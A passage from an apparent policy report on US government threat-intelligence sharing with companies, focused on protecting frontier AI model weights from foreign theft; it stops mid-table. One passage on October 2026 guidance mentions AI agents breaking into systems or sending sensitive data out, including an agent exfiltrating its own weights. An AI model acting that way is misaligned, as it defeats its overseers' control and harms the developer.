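The center had 10 partners at the start and more than 100 a year later, according to ExecutiveGov. NSA reported over 1,300 in fiscal 2024, and Walter put the number at about 1,500 in April 2025. This growth is good evidence that companies find the center worth joining, though its services are free and joining commits a company to little.

The count is a much weaker measure of protection. NSA doesn't explain what makes a company a partner, and the 1,300 may include many of the 1,000 that had enrolled in the free services. A small machine shop that only uses the domain-name filter would then count as much as a cloud provider that can protect millions of customers. NSA says its techniques have reached "billions of endpoints" (devices such as laptops and phones). A few very large technology companies must account for nearly all of these.

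A better measure would compare break-ins at enrolled companies with break-ins at similar companies that hadn't enrolled. It would also help to know how many intrusions companies found because of an NSA tip, and how long each tip took to arrive. NSA may have such figures, but it has published only individual cases and totals. For a frontier AI company, the number of partners matters least. It needs one good, timely warning, and 1,500 other partners don't make that much more likely unless some of them see the same attacker.

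### New leaders and a smaller workforce

Morgan Adamski led the center in its early years, and Walter took over in June 2024. On 3 April 2025, the day Walter gave the figure of 1,500 partners, President Trump dismissed NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, and Haugh's deputy, Wendy Noble, lost her post. David Luber, who oversaw the center as head of the Cybersecurity Directorate, retired that spring. An acting director ran NSA until Joshua Rudd, an Army general, took over in 2026.

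In May 2025, news outlets reported that NSA planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs. The agency doesn't publish staff numbers for the center, so it is hard to say how many of those jobs were lost there. Turnover probably harms this route more than the others, because the exchange depends on trust between individual analysts and their contacts at companies, and that trust is lost when an analyst leaves. SELinux, by contrast, kept working after NSA's developers moved to other jobs.

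Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director by August 2026, said the agency was holding extensive discussions with leading AI developers. The discussions were about giving NSA access to the companies' models for the voluntary testing system that followed a June 2026 executive order. Such talks may build relationships that help with security, but NSA wanted access for itself.

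### The AI Security Center and its guidance

NSA opened its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023 as a branch of the Collaboration Center. The center was to detect and counter foreign threats to AI systems, build partnerships with those who make and use them, and promote good security practice. NSA describes the goal broadly as defending "the Nation's AI", but its annual review is more specific and repeatedly refers to national security systems and defense suppliers. According to the review, the center's job also includes understanding threats to intellectual property, which would cover the theft of a model.

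The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA seems to have changed the name in October 2026. The site menu on NSA's (2026) announcement about quantum-resistant encryption, from around the start of that month, still had the old name, but an announcement of 20 October used the new one. The change seems to be only in wording, since the agencies' recent statements use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", and NIST's AI center has a similar new name. NSA's website still lists the center under the Collaboration Center.

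The center and its partners have published guidance on several subjects. British and US civilian agencies led the first document below, which NSA joined shortly after the center opened.

| Subject | Date | What it offers against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI systems securely | November 2023 | General advice on protecting models |
| Deploying AI systems made by others | April 2024 | A short passage on storing and isolating weights |
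| Protecting the data that AI systems use | May 2025 | Very little, since its subject is data |
| Chinese distillation of US models | September 2026 | Nothing direct, since it concerns models' answers |
| Handling incidents when testing AI | October 2026 | Advice for cases in which an AI agent moves sensitive data |

The April 2024 deployment guidance was the first that the center led. It recommends hardening the software interfaces for accessing the model weights, disabling hardware connections that aren't needed, and keeping the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. It also suggests using a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that normally stores encryption keys. These devices can't hold a model of several hundred gigabytes, so in practice the module would protect the key to the encrypted weights.

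This is sensible advice, but any good security engineer could have given it. NSA wrote the guidance for owners of national security systems and defense suppliers that install AI systems built by others. Such an organization might have one copy of the weights and no need to change them. A company that trains models has a much harder problem, because hundreds of researchers may need to run experiments on the weights across thousands of chips.

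The May 2025 data guidance mainly covers keeping training data accurate and free from tampering. It recommends recording where data came from, signing it digitally and checking it for malicious changes. These measures help a company trust what its model has learned, but they don't stop anyone from copying the model.

The NSA issued the October guidance with NIST, CISA and others (NSA, 2026). It gives ten practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions their users didn't intend, including breaking into systems or sending data outside. If an agent sent out its own model's weights, they would be stolen without a human thief. But the guidance is about testing AI safely and wasn't written to address foreign spying.

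### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

NSA, the FBI and CISA released their advisory on Chinese distillation on 8 September 2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of the practice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the general accusation in an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo also included a promise to share information about such attempts with US AI companies, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

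According to NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. US companies don't offer these models in China, so requests reach them indirectly. A developer may send requests to a "transfer station", a proxy service that passes them on through accounts the US company accepts. Some requests go through cloud providers or through resellers that combine many customers' requests and remove information about who sent them. Others use premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams. If the US company blocks one route, software automatically switches to another.

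The agencies recommend three countermeasures. AI companies should look for suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage. They should share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, because each sees only part of a campaign. They should also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful for training. This last measure may be difficult to carry out because, according to the advisory, distillers check the quality of the answers to detect such defences. A company that suspects the wrong customer will also give worse answers to a legitimate paying customer.

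Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public dates. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have been thinking of later updates to DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several lists carelessly. The advisory also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had openly published. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they give reason to doubt the details.

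The advisory is a good example of what exchange with companies can produce, since AI companies hold the records of who sent which requests. Intelligence may have helped connect those requests to particular Chinese firms. Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026, so at least part of the advisory's content was already public.

Distillers don't take the weights, however, so the advisory does little to help a company protect them. Following all three recommendations would give the company no more protection against a thief who gets into its internal systems or recruits someone who can.

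### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to give NSA a clearer duty to help prevent theft. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced the House version, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), on 11 June 2025. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly followed on 19 November with the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Neither bill has become law on its own, but Congress included a shorter provision based on their main idea in the annual defense law that December.

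| | House bill | Senate bill | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What NSA must write | An "AI Security Playbook" against theft | Guidance against theft or sabotage | Guidance against theft by foreign states |
| Model weights | Named | Named | Not named |
| Secret and public parts | Public guidelines, with an optional classified annex | Public best practices and classified briefing material | NSA chooses the level of secrecy and the readers |
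| Contact with AI companies | Interviews, round tables and visits | Interviews, round tables and visits | Collaboration if both sides want it |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

Both bills define theft broadly. They cover weights, model designs and "core algorithmic insights" taken through a cyberattack, an insider or a public interface, so distillation would count. Both also require NSA to visit places where companies develop AI, which would let its experts see how researchers work with the weights. Neither gives the agency a right to enter, so a visit would depend on the company's consent.

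The House bill goes further by asking NSA to identify any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. The description would have to cover staff vetting, security clearances and protection against spies. These requests are close to the question RAND left open about what government help SL5 would need. The bill states that this part doesn't authorize any regulation.

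It also exempts NSA's meetings with AI companies from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the open-meetings law that complicated the work of the Enduring Security Framework. The Senate bill has no such exemption.

The provision that passed, Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has required NSA's director since 18 December 2025 to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states. It is in the part of the act that contains the year's intelligence act, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, carries the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The guidance must identify weaknesses specific to AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help a foreign state most, and ways to detect and recover from attacks. NSA may work with companies that volunteer and may provide computing resources.

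The law puts little pressure on NSA because it sets no deadline and requires no visits or reports. Congress could therefore have trouble telling whether the agency is making progress. NSA doesn't seem to have published this guidance by early December 2026, almost a year later. It may have given a classified version to selected companies, which the law allows, but other companies would then get nothing.

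Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's proposed *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the AI Security Center run a three-year pilot program to share threat intelligence with AI developers. The intelligence would expressly cover attempts to copy a model's abilities and signs that someone has broken into a developer's network. NSA would have to write procedures for making the intelligence usable without exposing its sources, and it could not choose participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity.

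The pilot would be open only to developers that already serve the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency, so its entry condition is nearly the same as that of the free services. The bill also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", which is odd for a program aimed at companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers simply to "frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers", which is presumably what the drafters meant. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version of the annual intelligence bill in July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The Senate's pilot program had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

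## How classification limits what can be passed on

The Senate's proposed pilot would require agencies to make secret intelligence usable by outsiders without exposing its sources. They have been trying to do this for decades, but the version they can release often arrives late or leaves out the part that would have helped most.

### Why knowledge about defence is secret

Executive Order 13526 has set the rules for classification since 2009. Officials may classify information if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The subjects that qualify include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security, and defensive knowledge can involve all of them.

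Sometimes only the source of information is sensitive. *Project CAMBERDADA*, a set of leaked NSA slides published in 2015, describes how the agency read emails that people had sent to foreign antivirus companies with suspicious files attached. The emails yielded about ten possibly malicious files a day. NSA used these files to put about 50 signatures, patterns that identify malicious code, on the Defense Department's unclassified network. The files were hardly secret, since strangers had already emailed them to an antivirus company. But if NSA had published a signature within hours of each email, the company might have guessed that someone was reading its mail.

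Advice on stopping an attack can reveal that the agency knows how to carry it out. A description of what could still go wrong in a government system is useful to anyone who wants to break into it, which is presumably why the NSA classifies the risk assessments behind its capability packages.

### How a releasable version is made

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages between hackers who plan to attack network equipment makers next week. Officials with clearances get the full report. For everyone else, an analyst writes a "tearline", a passage that gives the substance without revealing the source. This invented example shows what might happen to each part of the report.

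| In the secret report | In the releasable version | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| The address of the server the hackers will use | The same address | Nothing, if it arrives in time |
| The plan to attack equipment makers next week | A warning to technology companies in general | The reason to act first |
| How the hackers move around inside a network | A general description, or nothing | Clues that still work after they change servers |
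| The intercepted messages | Nothing | A way to judge how reliable the warning is |

The analyst must also check whether the remaining text reveals the source. If only three hackers know a server's address, they will know from its publication that someone has got into their communications. The agency can wait until a company happens to notice the server, but this delays the warning. It can also put the address in a long list with others from less sensitive sources, but then readers can't tell which one matters.

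The agency that classified the information normally decides whether to release it, and an agency that only quotes the information can't lower its classification on its own. If an ally supplied the information, the ally must also agree to its release. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that when CISA's analysts copy part of an indicator into a new one, they give the new one the same classification as its source.

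Someone then has to move the text onto an unclassified network. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) presents a review of 2023 and 2024 by inspectors general from across the government. The Commerce and Justice departments reported that agencies had no way to transfer indicators from classified systems to unclassified ones, so they couldn't use the indicators to protect the unclassified systems. The Treasury said that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and often lacked any context once declassified.

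Delays were common too. The Treasury's security operations center received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and parts of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act on. The inspectors don't say how much classification contributed to these delays. Their predecessors had already named classification levels as a barrier in a 2019 report, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019).

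It helps to assign someone to rewrite classified intelligence so that it can be shared. For example, a Treasury office writes unclassified versions of intelligence about threats to banks and sends them to the financial sector after the department's intelligence staff have verified them.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to NSA, kept a major defensive discovery secret for more than twenty years. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys to thousands of military users was slow and expensive. James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, got an idea for avoiding this from a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In the method it described, the receiver would add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end, so the caller would need no key. In January 1970 Ellis showed that something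 similar was possible in principle for digital messages, but he had no practical way to do it.

In November 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. Early in 1974, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

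Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University knew nothing of this work when they published the general idea and a version of Williamson's method in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a more general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA. By the time GCHQ revealed its own work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died, websites were already using RSA to protect credit card payments.

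Secrecy delayed public knowledge of Cocks's method by less than four years, because academics discovered it independently. It may have delayed use of the method even less, since the computers of 1973 were too slow to make it practical for most purposes. GCHQ made little use of the discovery in the 1970s, and Ellis later told Diffie that the academics had done much more with it than GCHQ had. The academics also proposed digital signatures, which GCHQ seems to have missed.

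GCHQ had a reason to keep quiet, because its main work was reading foreign messages and good encryption would make that harder if foreigners used it. But secrecy could delay the spread of such encryption only until outsiders had the same idea, and GCHQ could not know how long that would take.

### DES and the attack its designers kept secret

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, and NSA examined it. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM and the government published every entry in the tables but did not fully explain why the designers had chosen those values.

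The designers had in fact chosen them partly to resist an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker obtains the encryption of many pairs of messages that differ in particular bits, and studies how the difference spreads from round to round. If one pattern of differences survives more often than it would by chance, it reveals bits of the key. In DES, the most useful pattern survives two rounds with a probability of about 1/234. For the full attack it has to do this six times in a row:

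(1/234)⁶ ≈ 1 / (1.6 × 10¹⁴)

The attacker therefore needs the encryptions of about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, far too many to obtain in practice. The cipher's strength depends heavily on details of the design. With the same eight tables in a different order, about 2³⁸ messages could be enough, roughly 500 times fewer.

IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers, in 1974. After discussions with NSA, they kept it secret because it would work against many other ciphers besides their own, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli researchers, rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had already known about it.

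In the meantime, critics suspected that NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables. A Senate committee investigated and found in 1978 that NSA had not tampered with the design, but it published only a summary, so outsiders again had to take the conclusion on trust. The critics turned out to be wrong about the tables but right that the 56-bit key was too short. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days by trying one key after another.

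The secrecy also harmed other cipher designers, who didn't know to defend against the attack. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, 13 years after IBM had learned of the attack. Biham and Shamir showed that the attack could break FEAL's eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages.

### Withholding a result or only the reasons

GCHQ withheld a result, so nobody outside could use it. IBM and NSA released the design of DES but withheld the reasons for it. The design still protected everyone who used it against an attack that was not yet public, so a bank in 1980 was clearly better off with the design alone than with nothing.

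But a user who doesn't know the reasons for a design can't safely change it, as the reordered tables show, or apply its lessons to anything else. He also can't easily tell a hidden strength from a hidden weakness. DES turned out to have a hidden strength, but Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator that NSA promoted decades later, gave people good reason to distrust unexplained numbers. NSA's capability packages also leave out some of the reasons for their designs. This matters less to an office that installs a package exactly as published than to a company that has to adapt one to unusual machines.

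### The 2011 pilot with defense contractors

In May 2011 the Defense Department began a trial to share classified attack data with private companies while trying to keep it secret. NSA supplied signatures and patterns of suspicious network behaviour, which Internet carriers used to filter traffic flowing to defense contractors and stop threats before they reached the contractors' servers. *NSA allies with Internet carriers to thwart cyber attacks against defense firms*, a June 2011 news story copied to the Infowarrior mailing list, reports that the trial tested two sets of these signatures and patterns. EPIC, the privacy group that had sued over Google's contacts with NSA, named the carriers as AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink when it requested records of the program.

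Officials said the government would not directly monitor the contractors' networks. Internal emails released by DHS (2011) show that secrecy made the program awkward to run. The department's director of privacy technology had heard "a rumor" that the pilot had started and asked whether it was true. The pilot had started, but the privacy assessment was unfinished. When he had asked earlier for a draft of the assessment, he was told that the program was too sensitive. That December, officials invited the contractors to a meeting about monitoring and consent and encouraged them to bring their lawyers, who also needed clearances because the meeting was at Secret level.

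In August 2011, William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said that about 20 companies were taking part in the pilot, which had produced hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions (Miles, *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*). Reuters reported in January 2012 that 17 companies were taking part, including the biggest US weapons makers, such as Lockheed Martin.

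A study that the department commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University was less favorable. The Pentagon gave it to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, the researchers thought the pilot had shown that carriers could be trusted with NSA's data and that the idea could work. But early on, the signatures were "stale when deployed", and the companies could have blocked many of the intrusions without them. Press reports at the time said that only two of the 52 cases of malicious activity detected during the pilot came from NSA data that the companies did not already have.

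Two of 52 is about 4%, which doesn't necessarily contradict Lynn, since one piece of malware can account for many attempted intrusions, and he didn't say how many of them the companies would have stopped anyway. Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, told Reuters that the pilot was neither perfect nor "bulletproof" but had provided some additional protection. According to the study, the measures were also expected to be most useful to companies with weaker defences, and the largest weapons makers were not among those.

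### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

DHS took over the relationship with the carriers in January 2012. In February 2013 President Obama ordered it to extend the program to all 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. The program became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

The Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program grew slowly. As of March 2014 it served companies in only three of the 16 sectors, and by May it had 40 customers, according to DHS OIG's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). Only two carriers were providing the service. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to use the data on their own networks, but most lacked the required security. Because some of the data was Top Secret, DHS had to vet each company's buildings, staff and systems, which could take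 eight months.

The carriers also received little useful data. DHS sent them 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, after analysts had reviewed each one by hand. One carrier complained that some indicators were redundant, that the format varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS could not check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the program. The carriers were maintaining expensive secure facilities to receive information, most of which they could have got without those facilities.

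DHS later opened the program to any organization based in the United States. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) lists three services: blocking malicious domain names, filtering email, and warning of suspicious network traffic. CISA was still advertising the program as the only commercial service that used classified threat information.

CISA shut it down in December 2023, along with a system that used similar data to protect civilian agencies. The agency shared no classified indicators in 2024. IC OIG reports that CISA had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted".

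### Useless secrets, or the wrong kind?

This history could mean that government secrets add little for a company with good defences. Such a company employs its own analysts, buys commercial threat data and learns from attacks on itself. Lockheed Martin, for example, disclosed in May 2011 that it had detected and stopped a "significant and tenacious" attack. The 2012 study, the carrier's 2014 complaint and CISA's 2023 decision all support this view, and they come from people with different interests.

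The government may also have tested only the least useful kind of secret. A signature matches code that someone has already seen, so an attacker can often avoid it by changing the code slightly. If the signature must first go through weeks of review, the attacker may have switched to other code, or a security company may have found the same code. NSA may well have known many things the contractors did not, and signatures may have been a poor way to tell them.

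Federal agencies' experience fits this explanation. The Washington Times (2018) reported that EINSTEIN, the government's own network filters, detected 379 of 39,171 incidents between April 2017 and October 2018, or about 1%. This rate somewhat understates the filters' performance, because federal incident counts include events such as lost equipment, which no network filter can detect. Still, such filters appear to miss a great deal even when the government runs them on its own networks.

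The evidence against secret signatures is strong only for companies that are already well defended. Small suppliers may well benefit, as NSA's later figures for European Command's suppliers suggest. We also do not know how carefully anyone measured the benefits. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that DHS's measures for the larger system that includes EINSTEIN did not gauge how well that system detected or stopped intrusions, so DHS could not describe the system's value. CISA's phrase "assumed successes" suggests that it had the same difficulty with its classified data.

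For a company with strong security, the more interesting secrets are who is targeting it, what they want and how they work once inside. For example, NSA once told partners that attackers were after one of their products. Neither the pilot nor its successor tested this kind of help, and nobody has published an evaluation of it. People who think the programs offered the wrong secrets can therefore cite only individual successes, mostly reported by NSA itself.

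### More releases at lower levels since 2020

NSA officials say that they now release much more. Kristina Walter, then head of the Collaboration Center, said in April 2025 that NSA had worked for several years to "get as much out of classified channels as we can" (GovCIO Media & Research). She said the aim was for defenders to understand attackers' techniques and help develop ways to detect them. NSA (2023) also describes its yearly public reviews as an effort to be more transparent.

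In 2011 contractors needed a secret program and a specially approved carrier to benefit from NSA's signatures, but now anyone can download some of them. In August 2020 NSA and the FBI published a detailed report on Drovorub, a hacking tool that they attributed to Russian military intelligence, with rules for detecting it. In December 2025 NSA, CISA and Canada's cyber agency added two detection signatures to their public report on the BRICKSTORM malware, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts*.

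IC OIG's review also fits Walter's account. The review found that the Defense Department, which includes NSA, shared no classified indicators with the private sector in 2023 or 2024. NSA's thousands of exchanges with companies in those years must therefore have relied on unclassified indicators, though the finding doesn't rule out classified briefings on other matters.

Unclassified information isn't always useful, however. CISA runs a free system through which agencies and companies automatically exchange unclassified indicators. The number shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to over 10 million in 2024, but one company supplied 89% of those in the public collection. Participation fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The Commerce Department said many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant, and the Department of Energy found companies were tired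 of receiving so many.

A public warning also reaches the attackers, who can then change their methods. Walter counts this as a benefit, because they have to pay for new tools. A private hint may be more useful to a company that is trying to watch an intruder without alerting him, and the Collaboration Center can give one without requiring clearances if NSA can phrase it safely. Outsiders can't judge how often NSA manages this, because they can't see what it holds back.

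## How clearances limit who can receive it

If an agency can't write a useful unclassified version, it can still share the secret, but only with people who hold clearances. A company that wants to keep the secret on its premises also needs its own clearance. Both kinds of clearance usually take months to get, and many people who build frontier AI models can't get one.

### What a company needs

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, according to the federal rule *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR). A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must need access to classified information for a "legitimate" government requirement. Protecting its own model weights from spies doesn't obviously qualify, though an agency could presumably make that part of a contract.

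The company must also be organized under US law and located in the United States. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must have personnel clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people and companies for the Defense Department, decides whether the company qualifies.

Finding a sponsor can be hard. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) draws on interviews, questionnaires and focus groups with 105 organizations, including associations that represent thousands of firms. Some participants said that government contracting staff were too busy to sponsor anyone or didn't know how. Agencies also rarely issue the form that proves a company needs classified information until they have awarded the contract, so newcomers struggle to get cleared in time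 to compete. A large contractor can act as sponsor instead, but smaller firms said this reduced their profit and could expose their proprietary information. These firms would benefit from easier rules, though companies of very different sizes made the same complaints.

Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to a company rather than a building. A cleared company still needs separate approval to store classified information, and further approvals for special rooms and computer systems.

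| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Review of foreign ownership, control or influence | Commonly 40 weeks or more |
| Personnel clearances for senior managers | On average 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret |
| Approval of secure rooms | 12 to 18 months |
| Approval of a classified computer system | 64 days on average |

At a March meeting between government and cleared industry, an industry representative gave the figures for rooms and a DCSA official gave those for computer systems, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Some steps can overlap, so adding up the times would exaggerate the wait. But a company that starts with no sponsor and no secure room will probably wait more than a year.

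### Foreign investors and foreign customers

DCSA must also be satisfied that foreigners can't use their ties to the company to get classified information. Under the eCFR rules, a foreign investor is a concern if it has the power to influence management in ways that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The remedy depends on how much power the investor has.

| The foreign investor's position | Possible remedy |
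|---|---|
| It can't elect a director | The board passes a resolution that names the investor and certifies that it will have no access to secrets |
| It may have a seat on the board but doesn't control the company | A security control agreement puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director |
| It effectively controls the company | A special security agreement denies it a majority on the board, and the most sensitive secrets may require a further government decision |

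DCSA looks at a company's foreign debts, contracts and income as well as who owns its shares. At the March meeting, an industry representative complained about the disclosure form's question on any agreement with a foreign person. Companies can spend months collecting the answers, many of which concern irrelevant commercial deals. An AI company with customers worldwide would have many such agreements to report.

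### What a person needs

To receive classified information, an employee must be a US citizen, pass a government investigation and sign a secrecy agreement. They must also have a "need to know", meaning their work on a classified contract requires that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle them to read every Top Secret document.

The secrecy agreement binds clearance holders for life unless the government releases them in writing. Those who break it can lose their clearances and jobs, and in serious cases go to prison.

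A company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its classified work requires. The rule expressly forbids building up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore can't have its whole security team cleared just in case a warning arrives.

For contractors' employees, a first Top Secret clearance now takes 243 days on average and a Secret clearance 197, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that covers vetting. The investigation takes 97 of the 243 days, and the decision that follows takes 126, more than half the total.

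These figures look worse than those in ClearanceJobs (2026) from March, which were 227 and 156 days, but the earlier ones covered only the fastest 90% of cases. If Top Secret cases moved at the same speed in both periods, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 390 days:

(243 − 0.9 × 227) / 0.1 ≈ 390

This is a rough estimate. Slow cases matter here because investigators usually need longer for applicants who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives, and AI companies employ many such people.

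All of these statistics call for some caution. GAO found many inaccurate or incomplete figures in the government's reports on clearance times for 2024. It also found that nobody measured some of the time at the start of the process. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a job-board article, states that 86% of the timeliness data was inaccurate.

The government can grant temporary access while the investigation continues, normally for up to a year. But temporary Secret access doesn't cover communications security information, the category that includes much of NSA's work on protecting encryption. About 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so for most citizens the obstacles are finding a sponsor and waiting for a decision.

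### Limited access for non-citizens

Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes even permanent residents. Non-citizens can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes this as access to one program or project, at a level no higher than Secret, until the work ends. The government grants it only if the person has a rare skill that is urgently needed for a contract and no suitable citizen is readily available.

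It also excludes intelligence, communications security and anything the government hasn't approved for release to the person's home country. A foreign engineer might therefore be able to work on a secret radar component, but couldn't read an intelligence report about hackers targeting his employer.

### How frontier AI companies measure up

AI companies don't seem to publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of the foreign graduates will have since become US citizens, and the sample includes academics, so the share of non-citizens at the companies is probably large but well below the 63% who took their first degree outside the United States.

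Even a moderate share of noncitizen engineers makes it harder to staff a team that needs clearances. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a company's engineers aren't citizens. If it picks five at random, the chance that all five can apply for a clearance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The company can choose its team by citizenship, but then it may have to leave out the person who knows the system best.

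A government order in June 2026 showed that a citizens-only rule fits these companies badly. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using two of the company's models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Many of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals, according to Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The order also covered customers, whose nationality is much harder to check, so staffing can't have been the only reason for the shutdown. Clearance rules may soon cover more of the companies' research, since NSA is considering them for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

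Foreign investment is probably easier to deal with. Japan's SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and state-owned funds from Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. A board resolution might be enough for investors who have no right to a board seat, though DCSA would consider all the foreign ties together.

Outsiders can't easily find out which companies have facility clearances. The rule forbids a company to use its clearance for advertising, although it may advertise jobs that require a personal one. What is publicly known about the main companies suggests the following:

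- Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services for Secret and Top Secret data, so parts of these companies must be cleared.
- OpenAI has at least some cleared staff. In January 2025 it said that researchers with clearances would advise on the use of its models at US national laboratories.
- Anthropic has offered special models to agencies that handle classified information since June 2025. This doesn't prove that Anthropic itself is cleared, because an agency or a cloud provider can run a model without the help of its maker's staff.
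- xAI has belonged to SpaceX, which launches spy satellites, since February 2026. DCSA assesses parents and subsidiaries separately, so SpaceX's clearance doesn't automatically extend to xAI.

The same separation matters at OpenAI, whose defense agreement is with a subsidiary. A clearance for the subsidiary wouldn't by itself let the parent's research security team read classified material. The British company at the center of Google DeepMind can't get a US facility clearance because it isn't organized under US law.

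Anthropic may also have trouble keeping a sponsor. In June 2026, Defense Department head Pete Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked the company out of its building "forever", according to Fortune (2026). Another agency or a cleared contractor could sponsor Anthropic instead. But the government may end a facility clearance when a company no longer needs access to classified information, so a political dispute over contracts could also cut off threat briefings.

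### A secret flaw in a server component

Suppose the security chief of an AI company has a Top Secret clearance and attends a briefing at an agency's office. She learns that a foreign intelligence service can take over a certain baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. The service can send a malformed login request to get in without a password, replace the server's firmware, and then copy model weights when the server loads them.

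This case is hypothetical, but in June 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a login flaw in widely used software for these controllers.

The chief returns to an engineer who maintains the company's server firmware and has no clearance. What she may tell him is limited.

| What she might say | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| "Attackers are known to target these controllers." | Yes, if she relies on public sources and doesn't hint that the briefing confirmed them |
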